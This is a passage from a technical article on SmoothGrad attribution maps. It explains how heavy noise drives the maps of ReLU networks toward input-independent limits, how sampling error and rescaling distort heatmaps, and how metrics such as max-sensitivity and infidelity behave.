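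This result supports averaging over a neighbourhood in which the network behaves consistently, but not necessarily with a σ that moves the noisy copies into regions where the network responds differently. Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more robust. This is compatible with Yeh and colleagues' result, which describes conditions under which smoothing helps.

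An attribution map that is the same for every input can be faithful. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so a constant map explains it correctly. A constant map loses information only when the model responds to different features at different inputs.

### The limit for a ReLU network

The bound on the difference between two maps shows that they approach each other, but it does not give their limit. For a ReLU network, this limit has a simple form. The network is piecewise linear with finitely many regions, so its gradient takes finitely many values. Each boundary between regions lies in a hyperplane n·a = c, for some vector n and number c.

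1. A noisy copy is x + σz. Its side of the boundary depends on the sign of n·x − c + σ(n·z).
2. As σ grows, σ(n·z) outweighs n·x − c, unless n·z is exactly zero, which has probability zero. The side then depends only on the sign of n·z.
3. There are finitely many boundaries. For almost every z, the copy therefore ends up in one region once σ is large enough, and stays there. That region is the same for every starting input x. Let g(z) be the gradient in it.
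4. Because the gradient takes finitely many values, the average of the gradients converges to the average of their limits.

So S_σ(x) → E[g(z)], the average gradient far away in a random direction. The input x does not appear on the right side.

The constants c have also dropped out. They come from the network's biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds to its weighted sums. Very far from the origin, the biases are negligible next to the sums, so g(z) is the gradient at z of the same network with all its biases set to zero. We can therefore estimate the limit map easily, without choosing a huge σ, by setting the biases to zero, feeding in images of pure Gaussian noise, and averaging the gradients of the logit. Max-pooling and average-pooling layers don't affect the argument. Any constant shift in a normalisation layer with fixed statistics counts as a bias.

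Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ_k a_k max(0, w_k·x + b_k), where w_k holds the incoming weights of unit k, b_k is its bias and a_k is its outgoing weight. As the noise level grows, the probability that each unit is on approaches one half, so the SmoothGrad attribution approaches ½ Σ_k a_k w_k. For example, the limit for max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + 2 max(0, x₂ + 1) is (0.5, 1). The limit depends on the weights and can rank the features, but it is the same for every input.

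The limit can also be zero. The function |x| equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and its two slopes cancel to give ½(1 − 1) = 0. A zero attribution at large σ therefore doesn't show that the feature is unused.

Because the map converges, its distance from the raw gradient levels off too, at the distance between the raw gradient and the limit map.

If the user explains a probability instead of a logit, the attributions of a ReLU classifier shrink to zero as σ grows, but their ratios usually approach fixed values. By the covariance formula, σS_σ(x) = E[z·P_c(x + σz)], where P_c is the probability of class c. Barring ties, P_c(x + σz) approaches 1_c(z), which is 1 if class c has the largest logit at z in the network without biases, and 0 otherwise. So σS_σ(x) approaches the average of z·1_c(z), which doesn't depend on x. Unless this average is zero, a heatmap rescaled to its own brightest pixel approaches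 the same picture for every input.

### When the features become equal

The function f = max(x₁, x₂) shows features becoming equal without the map vanishing. At the input (1, 0), the output is 1 and the raw gradient is (1, 0), because a small change in x₂ has no effect. At a noisy copy, the gradient is (1, 0) if x₁ is still the larger feature and (0, 1) if x₂ has overtaken it. The attribution of x₁ is therefore the probability that 1 + σz₁ exceeds σz₂. The difference z₂ − z₁ is Gaussian with standard deviation √2, which gives

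S₁ = Φ(1/(σ√2)) and S₂ = 1 − S₁.

| σ | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

As σ grows, both attributions slowly approach one half, and they always add up to 1. For large σ, the gap between S₁ and one half is about 0.28/σ. The map has the same limit at (0, 1), where only x₂ matters, so under heavy noise a reader can't tell from the map that only one feature determined the output, or which one it was.

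The attributions depend only on the gap between the two features relative to σ. Two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.5 are 0.1 apart, so at σ = 0.2 their attributions are 0.64 and 0.36, the same as in the row for σ = 2. When a network takes the larger of two similar values, noise in the usual 10–20% range is enough to split much of the attribution between them. With d features, each attribution tends to 1/d as σ grows.

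Let f₀ be the network without its biases. If swapping two features never changes the value of f₀, their attributions tend to the same limit as the noise grows, because swapping two entries of the Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution. The original network need not have this symmetry. For example, max(x₁, x₂ + 5) depends only on x₂ near the origin, but the 5 is a bias, so both attributions still tend to one half.

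The same reasoning applies to any rearrangement of the features that leaves f₀ unchanged, which makes equality more plausible for image classifiers than for models of tabular data. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, and many such networks then average over all positions before the final layer. If f₀ never changed when the image was shifted by one pixel in any direction, with pixels that leave one side returning on the other, the limit map would have the same value at every position within each colour channel, though the values could still differ between channels.

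Real convolutional networks have only part of this symmetry. Many reduce the resolution by a factor of 32 between the input and the last convolutional layer. Even without edge effects, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are then sure to leave the output unchanged, so the limit map would repeat in tiles of 32 × 32 pixels and could vary within each tile. Zero padding at the image edges breaks the symmetry further. In a table with columns for income, age and number of late payments, nothing makes the columns interchangeable, so there is no general reason to expect equal attributions.

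### When the features stay unequal

Changing one weight in the example prevents the attributions from becoming equal. For f = max(3x₁, x₂) at (1, 0), the raw gradient is (3, 0). The attributions are (2.49, 0.17) at σ = 1 and (1.61, 0.46) at σ = 10, and they tend to (1.5, 0.5) as σ grows. In the limit, each feature determines the output at half of the noisy copies, with a slope of 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the attributions have the same 3:1 ratio as the weights.

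A large σ can even reverse the raw gradient's ranking of the inputs. For f = max(x₁, 3x₂) at (1, 0), the raw gradient is (1, 0), so only x₁ has a local effect. The SmoothGrad attributions are equal at σ ≈ 0.47 and tend to (0.5, 1.5) as σ grows further. A map computed at a large σ therefore ranks x₂ well above x₁. This is arguably worse than a map with equal entries, which could at least alert a user that something has gone wrong.

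A feature that f doesn't depend on has a derivative of zero at every noisy copy, so its attribution is zero at every σ. For example, if max(x₁, x₂) is given an unused third feature, the attributions approach (0.5, 0.5, 0) as σ grows. Noise therefore can't make all attributions equal in a model with an unused feature unless they all go to zero. A linear model's attributions are its weights at every σ, so they are equal only if the weights are equal.

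Attributions can also be equal across features while varying across inputs. The function (x₁ + x₂)² gives both features the attribution 2(x₁ + x₂) at every σ, including zero, so noise doesn't cause the equality.

The limits below are for the signed average as σ grows without bound, and the last column compares them with the raw gradient.

| Model | Limit of the map | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, w·x + b | w, at every σ | Nothing |
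| Product, x₁x₂ | (x₂, x₁), at every σ | Nothing |
| Φ(3x₁ + x₂) | Zero, with the ratio 3:1 kept | The size of the attributions |
| sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) | Zero, with the ratio cos x₁ : cos x₂ kept | The size of the attributions |
| Logit of a ReLU network | Average gradient of the network without biases over random directions | Dependence on the input |
| Probability from a ReLU network | Zero, usually with ratios that are the same for every input | The size of the attributions and their dependence on the input |
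| max(x₁, x₂) | (0.5, 0.5) | Dependence on the input and any difference between the features |
| max(3x₁, x₂) | (1.5, 0.5) | Dependence on the input |
| max(x₁, x₂), with an unused x₃ | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Dependence on the input and any difference between x₁ and x₂ |

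## What does the heatmap show when the noise level is too high?

With enough noise, the two features of max(x₁, x₂) have almost the same expected attribution. If every pixel of an image had the same expected attribution, the exact heatmap would be a uniform grey square. Users seldom see one, because SmoothGrad estimates the heatmap from a limited number of noisy copies of the image, and plotting code stretches the estimate to full contrast. As σ grows, the expected differences between features shrink but the random error in the estimate does not, so the stretching mostly enlarges the error. The resulting heatmap can look as detailed as one made with a sensible noise level.

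### Sampling noise and the order of two features

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of a single value divided by √n. To compare two features, we can average the difference between their derivatives over the noisy copies. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0), this difference is +1 at copies where x₁ is larger and −1 where x₂ is larger. At σ = 10, the expected attributions are 0.528 and 0.472, so the expected difference is 0.056. The standard deviation of the difference at a single copy is just under 1, so 50 samples give a standard error of 0.14, which is two and a half times the expected difference.

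At this setting, maps made with 50 samples wrongly rank x₂ first 29% of the time and show a tie another 10% of the time. Getting the order right in 97.5% of maps requires about 1,200 samples, enough to make the expected difference 1.96 standard errors.

| σ | Expected difference | Standard error, n = 50 | Chance of the wrong order, n = 50 | Samples for 97.5% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.12 | under 0.1% | 10 |
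| 2 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 2% | 50 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 21% | 300 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.14 | 34% | 1,200 |

For large σ, the required number is about 12σ², so doubling the noise quadruples it. The last row, with a σ of 10, is relevant even though pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Two pixels with values 0.51 and 0.50 at a noise level of 10% are the same case, since their gap is also a tenth of σ.

Heatmaps are worse when the expected attribution shrinks toward zero, because sampling noise can then be larger than the attribution itself. For f = sin(x) at x = 0, the expected attribution is e^(−σ²/2), while the standard deviation of the sampled derivatives approaches 0.71 as the noise level σ grows. At σ = 3 the expected attribution is 0.011, and it takes about 15,600 samples per map to get even its sign right in 97.5% of maps. At σ = 5 it takes about 140 billion.

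Not every model has this problem. For f = Φ(3x₁ + x₂), the two derivatives have the ratio 3:1 at every noisy copy, so the errors in the two attributions rise and fall together and a single sample gives the correct ratio. The order of two features is unreliable only when their derivatives vary separately from copy to copy.

### How many samples are enough

Agarwal and colleagues prove a general result in their Proposition 1. If the gradient of f is never longer than L, then

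n ≥ C(L/ε)² ln(d/δ)

samples keep the whole map within a distance ε of its expected value, with probability at least 1 − δ. They leave the constant C unspecified, so the proposition gives the scaling but no actual number of samples. Halving ε quadruples n. The number of features matters little: with δ = 0.05, going from 15 columns of company data to an Inception-sized image multiplies n by only 2.7.

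The noise scale σ doesn't appear in the formula because the limit L holds wherever the noisy copies land. Over-smoothing affects n through ε. If the differences between features shrink in proportion to 1/σ, ε has to shrink in the same proportion to stay useful, so n again grows as σ².

The mean squared length of the error is at most L²/n, so with 50 samples the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.14L, regardless of σ and d. This error may be small compared with a large gradient but still much larger than the differences that remain in an over-smoothed map.

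*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error in a single attribution. If the sampled values lie in an interval of width r, then r² ln(2/δ)/(2t²) samples keep the error below t with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example at σ = 10, with r = 2, t = 0.056 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 2,300 samples, nearly twice the earlier figure, because the inequality holds for every distribution on the interval. The bound is even looser for a deep network, because the only general limit on r comes from multiplying the norms of all the weight matrices.

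Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer samples in their experiments than their theory requires. On the bankruptcy data, where they tried variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, even fewer samples were enough at the smaller variances. They also measured the largest distance between each test input's map and the maps of ten close neighbours. For SmoothGrad, this distance levelled off by about 200 samples, and sooner at smaller variances. Convergence was slower for a network stopped early in training, with 86% accuracy instead of 96%.

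This agrees with the standard-error formula, since narrow noise reaches fewer different gradients. But the networks had only ten units per hidden layer and at most 15 features, and the experiments measured distances between maps, not whether the features were in the right order. Smilkov and colleagues observed that little changes beyond 50 samples, but they used 10% noise, so this may not hold for large σ.

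### What rescaling and capping do

Suppose an artificial image has 10,000 pixels in 5,000 pairs, each with one pixel at 1 and the other at 0. The model adds up the larger value of every pair, so only the pixels at 1 have a non-zero raw gradient. At a noise level of σ = 10, the expected attributions are 0.53 for those pixels and 0.47 for the others, but estimates from 50 samples range from about 0.2 to 0.8. If the plotting code draws the lowest value as black and the highest as white, the expected difference between the two groups takes up only a tenth of the brightness scale. The rest is sampling noise, and the heatmap looks speckled like a raw gradient.

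Raising σ makes the map worse here, but a user could easily try it because speckle in a SmoothGrad map looks like a sign of too little smoothing. Raising n helps. With 5,000 samples, the real difference takes up about half of the scale. But the heatmap then shows a strong contrast between attributions that differ by only about 12%, and readers can't tell from the picture how close they are.

A coherent object can remain visible after the ranking of individual pixels has become unreliable. If the pixels with value 1 formed one solid region, a viewer would unconsciously average over neighbours, and the mean of 100 pixels has a tenth of the error of one pixel. In a real network, neighbouring pixels feed many of the same units, so their errors probably cancel less well than in this example.

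Rescaling also hides how much the attributions shrink. The attributions of Φ(3x₁ + x₂) are more than 30 times smaller at σ = 10 than without noise, but dividing each map by its largest value makes the two heatmaps identical. Dividing only by the maximum, without also shifting the minimum to black, does at least keep a map of nearly equal values looking nearly uniform.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels with extreme gradients can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. The explanation library SignXAI includes a function that clips a map at the 99th percentile of its absolute values and divides by that percentile. This scaling is sensible for raw gradients, but it also guarantees that about 900 pixels of a 299 × 299 map reach full intensity, even if the map contains only sampling noise.

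Zennit's documentation page *Visualizing Results* warns that normalisation can greatly change how interpretable a heatmap is. The library lets users set both ends of the colour scale, and using the same two values for every noise level would make the shrinkage visible.

### Signed, absolute and squared averages

Implementations also differ in how they average the gradients. The table below compares four averages for the earlier example, sin(4x₁) + sin(x₂) at the origin, with σ = 1. All four use the same noisy gradients and have no sampling noise.

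| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 4 | 1 |
| Average of signed derivatives | 0.0013 | 0.61 |
| Average of absolute derivatives | 2.55 | 0.69 |
| Average of squared derivatives | 8.00 | 0.57 |
| Variance of the derivatives | 8.00 | 0.20 |

The derivatives of x₁ cancel almost completely in the signed average. Absolute and squared derivatives can't cancel, and x₁ stays in first place.

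Taking absolute values after averaging, as Smilkov and colleagues did in their heatmaps of photographs, still lets positive and negative gradients cancel, but it turns sampling noise into positive attributions. With 50 samples, the signed estimate for x₁ has a standard error of 0.40, so its absolute value averages 0.32, far above the true value of 0.0013. x₁ outranks x₂ in about 13% of such maps.

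Averaging absolute or squared gradients doesn't prevent over-smoothing. For sin(x), the average squared gradient is ½(1 + e^(−2σ²) cos 2x), which tends to ½ for every x as σ grows. Without noise, the squared gradient is 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = π/2. The averages at these points are 0.57 and 0.43 when σ = 1, and both are 0.50 when σ = 2. The map can look more informative than a signed map because it doesn't vanish, but it no longer depends on the input. For max(x₁, x₂), whose derivatives are always 0 or 1, the signed, absolute and squared averages are identical.

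VarGrad maps the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* derives a series for it that contains derivatives of the gradient but not the gradient itself. A linear model therefore gets zero for every feature. For max(x₁, x₂), both features get the same value, S₁S₂, at every σ above zero, so VarGrad doesn't distinguish them even with very little noise. Dividing VarGrad by n gives the squared standard error of the signed map, which is useful in practice. The average of the squared gradients equals the variance plus the square of the signed average, and under heavy noise it often shows little more than where the gradient fluctuates.

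Erdem's *XAI Methods* (2022) compares attribution maps for a photograph of a dingo. The squared and variance maps removed much of the noise but also lost parts of the animal, such as the tail. Squaring would explain some of this at any noise level, because it turns a 3:1 ratio between two pixels into 9:1. The comparison covers only one image and averages ten maps from integrated gradients, a related attribution method, instead of raw gradients.

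#### What different sources call SmoothGrad

The July 2026 taxonomy by Sarpong and Commey defines SmoothGrad with the absolute value inside the average, unlike the 2017 formula. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, keeps the signed average. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) treats the squared version and versions multiplied by the input as separate variants. Sarpong and Commey also describe both SmoothGrad and VarGrad as estimators of the smoothed model's gradient. This isn't right for VarGrad, which gives zero on a linear model, while the smoothed model's gradient is the weight vector w.

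Software libraries differ just as much. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, offers the mean, the mean square and the variance, and averages whatever the chosen attribution method returns. Its gradient method returns absolute values by default, so using that method with SmoothGrad averages absolute derivatives unless the user turns this off. tf-keras-vis, a library for Keras, also takes absolute values for each noisy copy, and rescales the finished map by default. InterpretDL averages signed gradients.

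By default, MONAI, a medical-imaging library, squares the gradients, sums them, takes the square root and divides by the number of samples. This ranks the pixels in the same order as averaging the squared gradients, but quadrupling the number of samples roughly halves every value. A user who compares unscaled maps could mistake this drop for a real change in the attributions.

The default settings also differ. MONAI uses 15% noise and 25 samples, as does the saliency package documented on PyPI. Captum uses 5 samples, which gives a standard error equal to 45% of the gradient's standard deviation, and σ = 1 in the units of the input. For pixel values between 0 and 1, that σ is a noise level of 100%. If the user first divides the pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.23, the same σ is about 23% of the original range.

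### Multiplying the map by the input

Some methods multiply each attribution by the feature's value. Smilkov and colleagues explain that in a linear model, the weight times the value is the feature's contribution to the score. They also warn that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can create an edge in the product that isn't in the gradient map. They add that pixels with value 0 never show up, so a black ball on a white background stays dark however much it affects the score.

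If over-smoothing makes every attribution equal to the same constant, multiplying the attributions by the input gives that constant times the image, so the heatmap is a copy of the photograph. Its sharp edges and recognisable object come entirely from the input.

The result also depends on whether the multiplication by the input happens before or after averaging. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0) with σ = 10, multiplying the finished map by the input gives (0.53, 0). x₂ gets zero only because its value is zero, even though the result looks like a correct explanation. Captum applies the chosen method to each noisy copy, so a method that multiplies by the input uses the noisy values, and the expected result is (3.34, 2.81). x₂ is the maximum mainly in copies where noise has made it large, so it gets a substantial attribution that keeps growing with σ.

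### Clamping the noisy pixels

Gaussian noise pushes some pixel values below black or above white. For a pure white pixel, this happens in about half of the noisy copies, however small σ is. Captum, tf-keras-vis and MONAI leave these values unchanged. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats them as a source of noise in the map.

Clamping every colour value to the valid range keeps the noisy copies within a bounded region, so the limit for a ReLU network far from the origin no longer applies. Instead, as σ grows, each clamped value becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the map tends to the average gradient over such random images. This average is also the same for every input, so clamping doesn't prevent over-smoothing.

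The heatmap also depends on whether the code computes the gradient at the clamped copy or differentiates through the clamping step. In the second case, a clipped pixel has a derivative of zero at that copy. At σ = 0.15, a white or black pixel contributes to the average in only half of the copies, while a mid-grey one contributes in 99.9% of them, so the brightness of the photograph shows up in the heatmap. At σ = 10, each pixel stays within the range in only about 4% of the copies, and the whole map shrinks towards zero.

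## How can over-smoothing be detected?

A heatmap is poor evidence of over-smoothing, because sampling noise can look like detail when the colour scale is stretched. Four numerical scores for attribution maps are relevant to the noise level. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity, the largest change in a map between neighbouring inputs, and infidelity, the error when a map is used to predict changes in the output. Ye and Farnia define stability error, which measures how much a map depends on the training data, and fidelity error, its distance from the raw gradient. Max-sensitivity and stability error can keep improving while the map becomes useless. Infidelity and fidelity error can get worse, but whether that is a flaw depends on what the map should be faithful to.

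### Scores that favour a constant map

Let M(x) be the map that some method gives for input x. Its max-sensitivity is

SENS(M, x, r) = max ‖M(y) − M(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Lower scores are better, and a constant explanation gets the best possible score, zero. In *Time to Focus*, a 2022 benchmark of attribution methods for time series, the method Dynamask also scored exactly zero. This is probably because it forces every attribution to be 0 or 1, so small changes in the input don't change the map.

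For SmoothGrad, the L/σ bound on how fast the map changes keeps max-sensitivity below Lr/σ. Max-sensitivity therefore goes to zero as σ grows, for any network with a bounded gradient. Yeh and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that the smoothed map's max-sensitivity at x is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original maps at the noisy copies of x. Because this bound is an average, max-sensitivity at a single input can rise before it falls. For max(0, x − 0.5) at x = 0.3 with r = 0.1, max-sensitivity is 0 without noise, 0.14 at σ = 0.1, 0.04 at σ = 1 and 0.004 at σ = 10.

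Yeh and colleagues rescale every map to length 1 before computing the score, so shrinking a map doesn't improve its score, but a constant map still gets the best score. If the exact map has nearly vanished, rescaling also magnifies the sampling noise, which can worsen the score when x and its neighbours get independent noise. Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum from 50 random neighbours, which underestimates it because random points in a high-dimensional space rarely lie in the worst direction.

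Stability error concerns changes to the training set instead of the input. Ye and Farnia train one network on each of two training sets that differ in one example. They measure how far each network's map is from the average map over all possible training sets, and take the largest expected difference between the two distances. Two very different maps that are equally far from the average would contribute no error. Their experiments use a more direct measure, the distance between the maps of two networks trained on separate halves of the data.

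Their Theorem 6 multiplies the bound for the raw gradient by

(K/σ)^(1/(βc+1)),

where K depends on the sizes of the weight matrices, β limits how quickly the gradient of the training loss changes with the weights, and c sets the training step size, which is at most c/t at step t. Their introduction gives the improvement as a factor of 1/σ, but this is only right when βc is close to zero. With βc = 1, halving the bound takes four times as much noise, and with βc = 9 it takes 1,024 times as much. When σ is below K, the factor is greater than 1, so the theorem shows no benefit from a small amount of noise.

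The theorem covers only the version of SmoothGrad that rescales the noisy copies. Without rescaling, two ReLU networks have different limit maps, so the actual stability error can level off above zero. A low stability error doesn't show that the map still depends on the input, with or without rescaling.

### Distance from the raw gradient

Ye and Farnia define fidelity error as the largest expected distance between the SmoothGrad map and the raw gradient, over all training sets and inputs. Their Proposition 7 gives the upper bound on this error stated earlier, Λσ√d. They describe the error itself as growing in proportion to σ, but they prove this only for the upper bound.

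For images, this limit is useful only at very low noise levels. The paper's lemmas show that neither map can be longer than P, the product of the norms of the weight matrices, so the distance between them is at most 2P. If every norm is at least 1 and the network has two or more layers, Λ is at least P. On an Inception-sized image, Λσ√d then exceeds 2P once σ passes 2/518, a noise level of about 0.4%, so the limit provides no information at noise levels of 10–20%.

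For a smooth function, the error starts out proportional to σ² rather than σ. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* expands the SmoothGrad map as the raw gradient plus a series of higher-order derivatives, and with Gaussian noise the first correction is proportional to σ². For f = sin(x) at x = 0, the distance between the map and the raw gradient is 1 − e^(−σ²/2), which is 0.005 at σ = 0.1, 0.39 at σ = 1 and 0.99 at σ = 3. It levels off at 1, the length of the raw gradient, because the map shrinks to zero, and the error of any vanishing map levels off in the same way.

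The distance can also fall as σ grows. For example, suppose a function of one feature has slope 1 everywhere except where |x| is between 1 and 2, where it is flat. At x = 0, the distance is 0.27 at σ = 1 but only 0.08 at σ = 10, because few of the widely scattered copies land on the flat parts. A fidelity error that has stopped rising therefore does not show that more noise is harmless.

### Is the raw gradient the right reference?

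Measuring fidelity error means treating the raw gradient as correct. If the raw gradient is mostly meaningless fluctuation, as Smilkov and colleagues suspected, a smoothed attribution is not worse for being far from it.

Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two features, a and b, for which heavy smoothing improves the gradient map. The function's output is the mean of a and b plus a ripple between 0 and 0.5, and its gradient flips between (1, 0) and (0, 1) whenever the gap between the features crosses a whole number. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the raw gradient gives b no weight, yet raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very large neighbourhood gives roughly (0.5, 0.5) at every input. Yeh and colleagues call this smoothed map less sensitive and more faithful, which is correct for changes of more than one or two units.

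But heavy noise also gives (0.5, 0.5) at every input for max(x₁, x₂), where it is misleading because at (1, 0), for example, x₂ can rise to 1 without changing the output. In both cases the map is constant and lies about 0.71 from the raw gradient, so neither max-sensitivity nor fidelity error can distinguish the good map from the misleading one.

The speckle in the raw gradient may be faithful to the network, which is a reason to keep the raw gradient as the reference. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still treats the speckle's faithfulness as an open question.

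Part of the disagreement is about what "faithful" means. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) separates metrics that measure how well an explanation matches the gradient from those that measure how well it matches the function. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, cites both evidence that smoothing can drastically reduce faithfulness and Yeh and colleagues' proof that smoothing can increase it. Both can be true if they measure faithfulness against different things.

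Ye and Farnia would choose the amount of smoothing according to its purpose, favoring fidelity to the raw gradient for debugging a misclassification and stability for discovering patterns in the data. This is reasonable, but someone debugging a misclassified photograph may well want to know which visible change would have fixed it, and the raw gradient only describes changes too small to see.

### Infidelity and the blank map

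Infidelity compares the map with the output itself. For a random perturbation I, subtracted from the input, Yeh and colleagues define

INFD(M, x) = E[(I·M(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

The product I·M(x) is the drop in output that the map predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. A blank map, with every attribution at zero, predicts no change and scores E[(f(x) − f(x − I))²]. An informative map has to score lower than this.

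The raw gradient often fails to beat a blank map on infidelity. In the earlier example of a line of slope 1 with a tiny ripple, the raw gradient at x = 0 is about 7.3. With Gaussian perturbations of standard deviation 0.1, its infidelity is about 39 times that of a blank map.

Proposition 2.1 in Yeh and colleagues' paper gives the map with the lowest possible infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a generalised least-squares solution. If the perturbations are Gaussian with scale s, this solution is s⁻² cov(a, f(a)), with a drawn from N(x, s²I). It is the same formula that Agarwal and colleagues derived for SmoothGrad, so the optimal map is S_s(x). Expanding the square then gives, for any map M,

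INFD(M, x) = INFD(S_s, x) + s²‖M(x) − S_s(x)‖².

So infidelity also measures distance from a reference map, but the reference is now the SmoothGrad map at the scale s of the perturbations. For very small s, this reference approaches the raw gradient wherever f is differentiable, in line with Yeh and colleagues' Proposition 2.3. Infidelity partly avoids the dispute over whether the raw gradient is right, because the user instead states what size of change matters. But if s equals SmoothGrad's noise level σ, no other map can score better than SmoothGrad, even when σ is far too large. The user therefore has to choose s beforehand, for reasons unrelated to SmoothGrad.

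The table gives the scores for max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0). Max-sensitivity is computed with r = 0.1, and infidelity is given as a percentage of the blank map's score.

| σ | Max-sensitivity | Distance from raw gradient | Infidelity, s = 0.1 | Infidelity, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.11 | 1% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.34 | 11% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.51 | 26% | 24% |
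| 10 | 0.006 | 0.67 | 45% | 34% |
| Limit | 0 | 0.71 | 50% | 38% |

More noise only makes the map worse when the perturbations are small, but when they are as large as the gap between the features, infidelity falls until σ = 1 and then rises. Yeh and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the smoothing radius on MNIST.

Even the limit map (0.5, 0.5) has much lower infidelity than the blank map, because it correctly shows that raising the features never lowers the output. Beating the blank map is therefore necessary but far from sufficient. Infidelity does distinguish the two functions that share this limit map. With s = 5, the infidelity of (0.5, 0.5) is less than 3% of the blank map's for Yeh and colleagues' rippled function, but 45% for max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0).

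Sometimes no attribution map has much lower infidelity than a blank one. For sin(x) at x = 0 with s = 3, the best possible map lowers infidelity by only 0.2%, and the raw gradient's infidelity is about 19 times the blank map's. Changing σ can't fix this, because the output has almost no linear trend over input changes of size s.

Yeh and colleagues multiply each map by the constant that gives it the best score before computing infidelity, and *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses the same scaling. No map can then score worse than a blank one, since the constant can be zero. With Gaussian perturbations, the scaled score depends only on the angle between the map and S_s(x), so it can't detect whether the map has shrunk. It also gives a map and its negative the same score unless the constant has to be positive.

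#### When smoothing lowers infidelity

Theorem 4.2, the guarantee mentioned earlier, limits the smoothed map's infidelity to C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) times the average infidelity at the noisy copies. C₁ and C₂ are ratios with the same denominator, A, which is the mean squared gap between the changes that the copies' maps predict and the actual changes at x.

- C₁ is the mean squared difference between the actual changes at the copies and those at x, divided by A.
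- C₂ is the infidelity of the averaged map at x, divided by A. It is small when the errors of the individual maps cancel.

The theorem uses the largest value of each ratio over all inputs and guarantees an improvement over the copies' average when C₂ ≤ 1 − 2√C₁. For this to mean an improvement at x, that average also has to be close to the original map's infidelity at x, which Yeh and colleagues say is usually the case. The triangle inequality gives a smaller factor than the proof does, C₂/(1 − √C₁)², which works for any C₁ below 1.

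Neither version helps when the perturbations are tiny. A ReLU network is linear over a small enough change in its input, so the raw gradient at each copy predicts the change in output exactly. The numerator of C₁ then equals its denominator, so C₁ is 1 and there is no guarantee at any σ. In the table's s = 0.1 column, the raw gradient's infidelity is practically zero, and smoothing can only raise it. The theorem therefore requires perturbations that are wide compared with the gradient's fluctuations.

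#### Other perturbations

Perturbations can be non-Gaussian. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* uses two kinds from Yeh and colleagues' paper. One moves the image to a noisy version of a black baseline, the other removes square patches, and the best map differs between them. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a "no free lunch" theorem that no single method is best for every kind of perturbation. In its experiments, SmoothGrad and raw gradients did best on continuous perturbations, while LIME and several others did best when features were either kept or removed.

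Older tests that delete or insert the highest-ranked pixels have the same weakness. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that how these tests rank attribution methods depends heavily on what replaces a deleted pixel. Low infidelity also doesn't determine how a map divides effects that several features produce jointly. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proposes three principles for this division and finds that methods with low infidelity don't always follow them.

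### Direct checks

Some simpler checks need neither a reference map nor a choice of perturbations. They work best when run at several values of σ on unscaled maps, with each map's samples split into two independent halves.

If the length of the map falls towards zero as σ grows, the map is vanishing. Sampling noise hides this because it adds V/n to the expected squared length, where n is the number of samples and V is the sum of the variances of all the derivatives. The dot product of two half-maps, each averaged over a separate half of the samples, avoids this problem. Their errors are independent, so the dot product equals ‖S_σ(x)‖² on average.

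**Similarity across unrelated inputs.** This test computes maps of the same logit for several unrelated inputs and takes the cosine similarity of each pair. A cosine that rises towards 1 as σ grows suggests over-smoothing. A high value alone does not, because a linear model gives 1 at every σ. Each input needs its own random noise. With shared noise, x + σz and y + σz usually lie in the same linear region of a ReLU network when σ is large, so even their sampling errors match. With independent noise, sampling error lowers the cosine, which can hide over-smoothing. Replacing each squared length in the cosine formula with the dot product of that input's two half-maps, each averaged over half the noise samples, corrects for this. For a ReLU network, each map can also be compared with the limit map, which is computed from the network without its biases.

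**Concentration.** Over-smoothing can be detected by measuring how widely attribution is spread across features. One measure is (Σ|a_i|)²/Σa_i², where a_i is the attribution of feature i. It is roughly the number of features that share the attribution. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0), it is 1 without noise, 1.57 at σ = 1 and 1.99 at σ = 10. Counting non-zero attributions, which *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* describes as a common measure of complexity, is less useful here because the count jumps from one to two with any noise and then stays there. For d features with equal attributions, the first measure is d, but for a map of pure Gaussian sampling noise it is only about 0.64d, so a heavily over-smoothed map may never reach d in practice. The measure only detects over-smoothing that makes attributions equal across features. For max(3x₁, x₂), it approaches 1.6 rather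 than 2 at every input as σ grows. A high value also doesn't prove over-smoothing, since a model that uses all its features equally gives d at σ = 0.

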